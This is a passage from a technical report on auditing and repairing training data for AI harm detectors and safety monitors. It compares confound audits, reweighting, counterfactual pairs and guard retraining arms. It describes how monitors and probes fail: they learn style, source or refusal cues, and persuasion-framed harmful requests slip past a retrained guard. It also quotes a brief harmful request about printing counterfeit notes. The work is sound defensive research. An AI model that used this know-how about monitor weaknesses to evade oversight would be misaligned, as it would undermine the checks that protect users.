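| 200 | 0.029 | 0.557 | 0.502 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.508 | 0.543 | Nearly 100% |

With 50 texts a side, no result can pass, because the interval is always wider than the allowed range. This seems right, since such a small sample can't show that a feature is well matched. About 1,000 test texts a side is a sensible minimum for a tolerance of 0.55, and the baseline needs more texts for training. *CheckMIABench* used 4,000 a side for training. Smaller samples can also raise false alarms. One of the random splits that Meeus and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.551, even though a random split has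 no systematic difference.

The calculation above assumes that lengths are normally distributed, which is unrealistic because it implies that about 2% of the untrimmed standard texts have a negative length. On real data, the auditor should compute the AUROC directly from the pairs of texts.

An AUROC for raw length can also miss a difference in spread. If both classes averaged 60 tokens, with a standard deviation of 8 for harmful texts and 30 for standard ones, the AUROC would be 0.50. But a rule that flagged every text of 47 to 73 tokens would catch about 91% of the harmful texts and 35% of the standard ones. A decision tree or another classifier that can learn ranges would find such a rule. Shi and colleagues matched the number of texts and the total number of tokens on each side, which equalises the average length but not the spread. Their word-count baseline would probably have caught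 a large difference in spread, but comparing the two length distributions directly would be better evidence.

Testing many features separately also produces false alarms. If ten independent features are all perfectly matched, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Whether the data passes should therefore depend on the combined restricted baseline, and the single-feature scores should help to find the cause if it fails.

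### Deciding what a failure means

The data passes if the confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance, fails if it lies entirely outside, and is undecided if it crosses the limit. The trimmed length data with 500 texts a side is undecided because its interval runs from 0.54 to 0.60, even though the difference from 0.5 is significant.

The researchers should write down in advance how they will respond to each audit result. If the result is undecided, they can collect more texts. If the data fail, they can repair them, fill in the missing cells of the two-by-two test, or run the warmup evaluation as planned without claiming that a pass shows anything about harm. Any of these can be reasonable if the choice doesn't depend on whether the method later passes.

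A flawed dataset can be hard to give up, as research on membership inference shows. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used WikiMIA after others had shown that its two classes can be told apart by date. The paper acknowledges the problem and explains that few other benchmarks work for closed models, whose training data is secret. The choice is understandable, but it makes the results hard to interpret. The paper's main attack had an AUROC of 0.64 on one version of GPT-3.5, while Meeus and colleagues got about 0.99 on WikiMIA by counting words.

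Repeated audits can undermine a rule about failures. A feature whose true AUROC is exactly 0.55 has about a 5% chance of passing a single audit. If the researchers draw a new sample after each failure and try up to five times, the chance of passing rises to 23%. They should limit the number of attempts in advance, and after a repair they should use texts that were not in the earlier audit.

### Reporting every result

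The report should include each baseline's score with its confidence interval, the sample sizes, the same-distribution reference, the planted-difference check and all earlier attempts. It should also include the scores that passed, because readers need to know whether five good results came from five baselines or thirty. The blind scores should appear next to the method's own score on the same test texts. *FiMMIA* treats the baseline's score as a lower bound that a proposed attack should beat, and a harm detector should likewise beat the restricted baseline by a clear margin. Beating it does not show that the rest of the detector's score comes from harm.

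If the texts are safe to share, publishing the data and code lets other people try stronger baselines. Das and colleagues could test several membership-inference datasets as released, but they had to recreate others from published descriptions and couldn't be sure the copies were close enough. When harmful texts are too dangerous to publish, researchers can still release the surface-feature counts for each text, which are enough to rerun the restricted baseline.

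### A specification to fill in

This specification is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard. The starting values are judgements, and a project with a small expected effect should choose stricter values.

| Item | Entry | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Date and person responsible | | Before the warmup evaluation |
| Claim that a pass should support | | One sentence |
| Version of the data | | Final version, after all filtering |
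| Table of source against label | | No source with only one label |
| Surface features that must match | | Length, punctuation, formatting, function words, questions and commands |
| Features to record only | | Topic, alarming phrases |
| Restricted baseline | | Decision trees on all the matching features together |
| Same-pipeline comparison | | Full-text classifier; one harmless batch on standard topics and one on the harmful subset's topics |
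| Search for rare markers | | Short word and character sequences; at most 5% of harmful texts caught at 1% false alarms |
| Same-distribution reference | | 100 random splits of the standard data; average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Planted difference | | A marker that the baseline can use, in 20% of one side; AUROC of about 0.60 |
| Tolerance | | Whole 90% interval between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Sample size | | At least 1,000 test texts per side, plus 4,000 for training |
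| Rule for splitting the data | | All near-copies of a text in the same part |
| If the result is undecided | | Collect more texts, once |
| If the data fails | | Repair it and repeat the audit on unused texts, or drop the claim about harm |
| Maximum number of audits | | Two, both reported |
| Where the full results will appear | | Next to the method's own scores |

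## Repairing the data, and where repairs fail

Researchers who find a confound can drop some texts, change how much each one counts, rewrite them or add new ones. Adding text is one of the older repairs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that human raters had labelled toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments, and a classifier trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

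Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic, until each over-represented identity term was back in balance. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because the imbalance varied with length. The new classifier treated the identity terms more evenly, and its overall performance changed little. But encyclopaedia prose is very different from arguments on a discussion page, so the repair may have replaced part of a vocabulary confound with a source confound. A network could learn that "gay" is harmless in an encyclopaedic sentence and still treat it as a sign of toxicity elsewhere.

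### Matching lengths and reweighting

To match lengths, a researcher sorts both classes into narrow length bands and keeps equal numbers from each class in every band. This can discard a lot of data. In the earlier length audit, harmful texts averaged 20 tokens (standard deviation 8) and standard texts averaged 60 (standard deviation 30). To give the standard texts the same length distribution as the harmful ones, the researcher has to keep a text of length *x* with a probability proportional to

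*f*(*x* | harmful) / *f*(*x* | standard)

where *f* is the density of lengths in each class. This ratio peaks at about 9.8, near 17 tokens, so at most one standard text in 9.8 can stay. A pool of 10,000 would shrink to about 1,000, nearly all of them unusually short. Cutting the long texts down would save more of them, but would leave broken endings in only one class.

Reweighting keeps every text and changes how much each one counts in the training loss. For a surface feature *s* and a label *y*, the weight

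*w*(*s*, *y*) = *p*(*s*) · *p*(*y*) / *p*(*s*, *y*)

makes the feature and the label independent in the weighted data. Here it is for 2,000 texts in which style matches the label 95% of the time.

| Texts | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 950 | 0.53 | 500 |
| Harmful, polite | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Standard, blunt | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Standard, polite | 950 | 0.53 | 500 |

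Fifty polite texts now carry half of the harmful class's weight. The 1,000 harmful texts are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Labelling errors in the polite texts also have more influence. If ten of the 50 are mislabelled, those ten carry 10% of the class's weight instead of 1%.

Neither repair can fill an empty cell. This is probably the main reason training-side fixes such as reweighting did not close the gap between sources in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out study, where 11 of the 17 datasets had only one class. Reweighting can't add harmless prompts in the format of a dataset that contains only attacks, or any examples from the dataset held out for testing. A network that already fits its training data also has almost no error left for the weights to multiply.

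### Counterfactual editing

Matched pairs fill the empty cells, because each harmful text gets a harmless partner in the same style. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, made such pairs for other tasks. They asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did nearly as well on each kind as classifiers trained on that kind alone.

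Later attempts to use such data had mixed success on datasets from other sources. Joshi and He (2022) tried to explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They agree that the words people edit are genuine signs of the label. But an editor can often reverse a label by changing one sign, and training on the edited text may keep a model from learning the signs that nobody edited. They also found that the edits could strengthen spurious correlations already in the data.

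The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kinds of changes the edits cover. If every editor turned "build a bomb" into "build a shelf", a model would learn a lot about dangerous nouns but very little about dangerous purposes. Editors would also have to change who the victim is, whether the owner has consented, and what the user plans to do with the answer.

### Changing only the span that decides the label

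Wu and Wei (2026) applied this idea on a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They wanted to measure how probes improve with more labels, but on many public safety datasets a probe was close to its ceiling after only 32 labels. They built six datasets made of pairs, each with about a million or more examples.

Each pair starts from a public text, which may go into a fixed frame such as a question or a jailbreak template. The two examples differ only in the span that decides the label. The label comes from how the pair was made or from existing annotations, and both examples stay together in either the training set or the test set.

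| Dataset | Same in both examples | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The subject and the sentence template | The stated fact |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | The fact the user claims |
| Policy violation | The content and the question about it | The policy clause |
| General harm | As much of the request as possible | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | The jailbreak wrapper and the assistant's refusal | The request inside |
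| Prompt injection | The surrounding document and the assistant's refusal | The request inside |

The policy-violation design uses the same content twice, once with a clause it breaks and once with a clause it does not, so the content's length, style, source and harmfulness can't predict the label. The clause might still predict it, because people break some rules more often than others. A baseline given only the clauses would test this.

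For general harm, Claude rewrote public red-team requests as a real person might type them and wrote a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer produces passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its twin asks the same about "stage money" notes. The median pair differs by seven words, and only 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer, so saying that "only the span" changes is less exact here than for the other datasets.

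Writing so many matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples created new cues. A writer making a theft harmless will probably change the property to the user's own, so "own" becomes a marker of the harmless class. Wu and Wei used a word ledger to catch this. Every minute, a program counted the pairs in which each word appeared on only one side. Once a word had 30 more such pairs on one side than on the other, the program listed it for use on the other side, and the model had to include it there in later pairs.

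The ledger did not keep every word balanced between the two sides. By the end, "own" appeared only on the harmless side in 14,815 more pairs than only on the harmful side, and "never" was skewed the other way by 13,896 pairs. A final round of edits reduced these gaps to 5,988 for "own" and 7,377 for "never". With about 523,000 pairs, a rule that used only the word "own" would have had an AUROC of 0.514 before the edits and 0.506 after them. The advantage over chance from one such word is tiny, but the effects of many can add up, and the ledger did not track patterns longer than two words.

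The way the changed span fits the rest of the text can also be a cue. In the truth dataset, one true statement gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi and its false counterpart gives it as Angelo, so spelling alone is enough to identify the true one. For statements about given names, a classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85.

### Keeping the topic out of a harm direction

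Pairing requests by topic is a looser repair that doesn't require shared wording. For example, a harmful request about locks goes with a harmless one about locks. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used topic-matched requests to compute a harm direction, the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

The reason for pairing is easy to see with a simple model. Suppose that the activations for request *i* are the sum of a topic part *t*ᵢ and, if the request is harmful, a harm part *h*. The harm direction is then

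*v* = average of [(*t*ᵢ + *h*) − *t*ᵢ] = *h*

because the topics cancel. If the harmless requests are about unrelated topics instead, a difference in topic remains. Say that dangerous topics add 3 units in one direction and harm adds 1 unit at right angles to it. Projected onto the resulting direction (3, 1), a harmful request on a dangerous topic scores 10 and an ordinary harmless request scores 0. A harmless request on the dangerous topic scores 9, so the monitor would almost certainly flag it.

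In an ablation that varied the harmless data used by the INSEP method, topically distant data worked better than near matches. A difference in aim could explain this. If a method has to remove or isolate all of a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, the topic is part of the target, so near matches would cancel some of what the method needs and distant data would be the better choice. If the aim is to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same subject, distant data may do better only because it makes the evaluation easier. Testing both versions of the method on harmless texts about the dangerous subject would help distinguish these explanations.

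### Rewriting one class or both

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* has the most direct comparison of data repairs for harm detectors. The study used 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. One version was the original wording, and a language model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Gemma-4-31B-IT, the protected model, answered 340 of the indirect requests and only 12 of the blunt ones.

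The study then retrained Qwen3Guard, a classifier that screens requests, on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Each version of the training data had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, some repeated where necessary.

| Arm | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | No retraining | No retraining |
| B | 450 requests in their original wording | 1,350 WildChat prompts |
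| B + OR-Bench | Same as B | B's prompts and 1,350 look-alikes from OR-Bench |
| C | 450 requests in three wordings | 1,350 WildChat prompts |
| D | Same as C | 450 WildChat prompts in three wordings |
| D + OR-Bench | Same as C | D's prompts and 1,350 look-alikes from OR-Bench |
| E | Same as C | 450 safe requests with alarming words, in three wordings |
| F | Same as C | D's and E's prompts |
| G | Same as C | D's prompts and 1,500 safe requests with alarming words, in three wordings |
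| H | Same as C | Same as F, with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on them |

After training, the study set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of a separate pool of 10,000 WildChat prompts. The next table gives averages over three training runs. Its first column covers the 105 held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered, and its second covers 24 harmful test sets from other benchmarks.

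| Arm | Indirect requests caught | Caught on other benchmarks | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, indirect prompts | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.8% | 44.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| B | 42.2% | 46.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| B + OR-Bench | 3.5% | 33.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| C | 97.8% | 64.0% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| D | 88.9% | 55.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
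| D + OR-Bench | 91.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| E | 40.0% | 18.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| F | 90.2% | 53.1% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| G | 87.6% | 50.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| H | 87.6% | 52.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

(For D + OR-Bench, the paper elsewhere gives false-alarm rates of 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 1.6% on indirect ones.)

In arm C, researchers rewrote only the harmful class. The guard caught nearly all the indirect harmful requests, but it also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. In arm D, where they rewrote both classes with the same instructions, these false alarms fell to 1.1%, but recall also fell by about nine points. False alarms fell even more in the same experiment on Llama Guard 3, from 38.3% to 1.3%.

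According to the study, the guard in arm C had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. That is probably part of the explanation, but the rewriting model also leaves its own signature, which can survive paraphrase. If a model also wrote the indirect test prompts, the guard could have reacted to that signature instead. Length could matter too, since the indirect harmful requests had a median of 46 tokens and the direct ones 20. Measuring false alarms on harmless prompts that the rewriting model had put into direct wording would help separate these explanations. Rewriting both harmful and harmless prompts is sensible whichever explanation is right.

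The held-out requests share their sources and rewriting model with the training data, so arm D's 88.9% is optimistic. On other benchmarks, arm D caught 55.3%, compared with 44.2% for the unchanged guard. This improvement is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the repair carries over to other data.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

Retraining on harmful requests made the guard more sensitive to alarming words. After retraining, Arm B flagged 13.7% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 0.4%, presumably because alarming words appeared mostly in the harmful training examples. An obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. DATE-LM used such prompts to test methods, but here they were part of the training data.

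The remedy worked badly. Adding OR-Bench prompts to arm B lowered the share of indirect harmful requests it caught from 42.2% to 3.5%. Adding them to arm D did no damage on the held-out requests, but it removed the entire gain on other benchmarks. On requests framed as persuasive arguments, the share caught fell from 36.1% to 3.5%. XSTest false alarms fell by only about one point.

The study's explanation is that the guard learned to discount the style of OR-Bench prompts, which are indirect requests on sensitive subjects and are all labelled safe. Persuasion attacks are written in much the same way. A researcher who had looked only at arm D's held-out results would have seen a slight improvement.

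Arms F to H used look-alikes more carefully, with alarming words in safe requests at all three levels of directness. This lowered XSTest false alarms from 9.4% to 6.8%, and using 1,500 such requests instead of 450 brought no further benefit. Arm H also added a penalty to the loss for each harmless example:

loss = −log *p*(correct label) + Σₖ *s*ₖ (log *s*ₖ − log *t*ₖ)

Here *s*ₖ and *t*ₖ are the probabilities that the retrained and original guards, respectively, give verdict *k* (safe, unsafe or controversial). The sum is zero when the two guards' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. With this penalty, false alarms fell to 4.8%, but the share of persuasion requests the guard caught was 13 points lower than in arm D. XSTest has only 250 harmless questions, so the difference between 6.8% and 4.8% could easily be noise.

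Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found another side effect. They trained probes on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 1,400 of the harmless prompts came from collections of safe prompts that sound harmful. For each test, they set a probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

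With the threshold set on alarming but harmless prompts, a linear probe typically caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. But at this threshold the probe also flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the model refused 4% of them. When the threshold was set on these wrapped prompts instead, the probe caught 8 points fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. Setting the threshold on alarming but harmless prompts had mostly moved the false alarms from one kind of harmless prompt to another.

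### Writing alarming but harmless prompts

Mishra and colleagues created new alarming prompts for this test by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary Alpaca instructions and asking it to make one or two words or phrases in each sound violent or criminal. The model had to preserve the meaning of the request and keep it to no more than about 1.5 times its original length. One result was a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay, and another was for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

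They added these limits because without them the model had either packed violent words into every request it rewrote or changed what the request asked for. The density of violent words makes the prompts easy to recognise. A request whose meaning has changed may no longer be harmless, so its label is unreliable.

Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each original with its rewrite, in no fixed order. It had to confirm that the request was unchanged, neither text was harmful, and the rewrite sounded more alarming. The researchers also removed rewrites more than twice as long as the original and those in which the model had refused, hedged or merely repeated the text, which left 236 prompts.

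The only manual check covered ten pairs, of which about two were weak. That sample is so small that the true share of weak rewrites could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The prompts also sound like deliberate wordplay, such as talk of murdering synonyms, rather than things people commonly say. They are useful for testing whether a monitor reacts to single words, but not for estimating how often it would raise false alarms in real use.

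### Mixing sources within each class

Taking each class from several collections makes it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of any one collection. Mishra and colleagues took their 2,000 harmful training prompts from nine collections and their 2,000 harmless ones from seven. Only OR-Bench and CoCoNot contributed to both classes.

| Source | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 336 | 377 |
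| CoCoNot | 197 | 184 |
| Seven other collections | 1,467 | 0 |
| Five other collections | 0 | 1,439 |

Giving every prompt the majority label of its source would label 87% of them correctly. Mixing sources therefore made the relationship between source and label more complicated but did not remove it. To remove it, every source would have to contribute harmful and harmless texts in the same proportion. A classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out prompts from the same collections, but 0.75 on prompts reworded to look like the opposite class.

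The same researchers handled near-duplicates well. They grouped each prompt with its rewrites, its matched partner and any prompt with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. If the elements are words, two requests that share eight of the ten distinct words between them score 0.8. A program then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. This keeps near-copies from being split between the two sets, but it doesn't make the two classes any more alike.

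The source of the harmless prompts can also affect the threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* first took the harmless prompts for arms B, C and D from OpenAssistant, a different collection of conversations, while still setting thresholds on WildChat. Every arm's threshold rose above 0.99, and arm B did worse than the guard without retraining. The retrained guards had probably learned to treat features of OpenAssistant prompts as signs of safety, and many WildChat prompts lacked those features.

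Arm E had a similar problem because its harmless texts included no ordinary prompts. It scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts near 1. To keep false alarms within the 1% limit, the threshold had to rise to 0.9995, so the guard would miss even a harmful request that scored 0.999. Arm E's false-alarm rate on XSTest was only 0.3%, but it caught just 18% of harmful prompts on other benchmarks.

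Using WildChat for both training and calibration solved this problem for WildChat, but not for other traffic. With thresholds set on WildChat and before any retraining, the study's seven main monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of ordinary prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of 1%.

### When the model's refusal is the confound

A training set can also confound harm with the model's own behaviour. Mishra and colleagues reproduced Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with two averages, one from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and the other from 100 harmless requests that it answered. Refusal matches harm perfectly in this data, so the monitor may detect that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful.

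Latent Guard's original recipe tries to weaken the link by adding harmful requests that the model answered, along with more that it refused. But safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which supply the harmful examples. In 14 of the 15 models tested, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful average. With exactly 95%, that average is

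*μ* = 0.95 *μ*(refused) + 0.05 *μ*(answered)

It has moved only a twentieth of the way from the refused requests to the answered ones. The extra examples changed the monitor's AUROC on reworded prompts by at most 0.006.

Removing the template text that marks the start of the assistant's reply, as was done for Latent Guard, lowers the refusal rate but can leave fewer usable examples of compliance. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests the model seemed to accept rose from 39 to 226. But the share of these that were real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, so the number of usable examples fell from about 34 to 23. Across models, most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent replies.

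Training on a larger dataset, labelled by source regardless of how the model responded to each request, had more effect on some monitors. The researchers measured how closely each monitor followed its own model's refusals, on a scale where 0 means the monitor's score is the same for every model. For a linear probe applied just before the reply, this measure fell from 0.25 to 0.12 when the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples per class. For Latent Guard, it stayed at about 0.42 because the method's averages still mainly reflected the contrast between refused and answered requests.

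The probe lost its advantage as it became more independent. With 100 examples per class, it typically caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did at the same false-alarm rate, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Much of its earlier success apparently came from detecting the model's tendency to refuse.

### What matching costs

Matching tends to remove the cases that are hardest to match. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* began with 714 requests and dropped 67. The rewriting model refused to rewrite 29 of these, mostly about biology, so the repaired data under-represents one of the most dangerous subjects. Another 24 had direct and blunt versions that were paraphrases of each other. Of the 647 that remained, 242 needed more than one attempt.

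The rewrites were also less distinct than intended. Two human annotators checked 100 sets of three versions and judged that 97% and 100% of the sets kept the original intent. But they put all three versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. They usually recognised the indirect version but often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one.

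Filters meant to improve a dataset can add new artefacts. Wu and Wei rejected a general-harm pair if its harmful request contained words such as "hack", "steal" or "illegal", or if its harmless counterpart contained phrases such as "quietly" or "without getting caught". As described, each rule applies to only one side of the pair, so any remaining request containing "steal" must be harmless and any containing "quietly" must be harmful. The word ledger and the instruction to keep the wording alike probably make such requests rare, but auditors should check for them with a blind baseline.

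The first rule also removes evidence that a detector could use on real traffic, and harmful requests can become too mild without their obvious wording. An automatic check flagged 5.26% of the general-harm pairs (about 27,000), mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs because a dangerous request may still be dangerous after one noun is changed. Some of the labels may therefore be wrong.

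If a filter will handle real traffic, it makes sense to keep some natural harmful text in its training data and to choose its threshold on natural prompts. A warmup evaluation can omit the obvious cues. In either case, the repeat audit needs a baseline that can detect patterns introduced by the rewriting model as well as the original confound.
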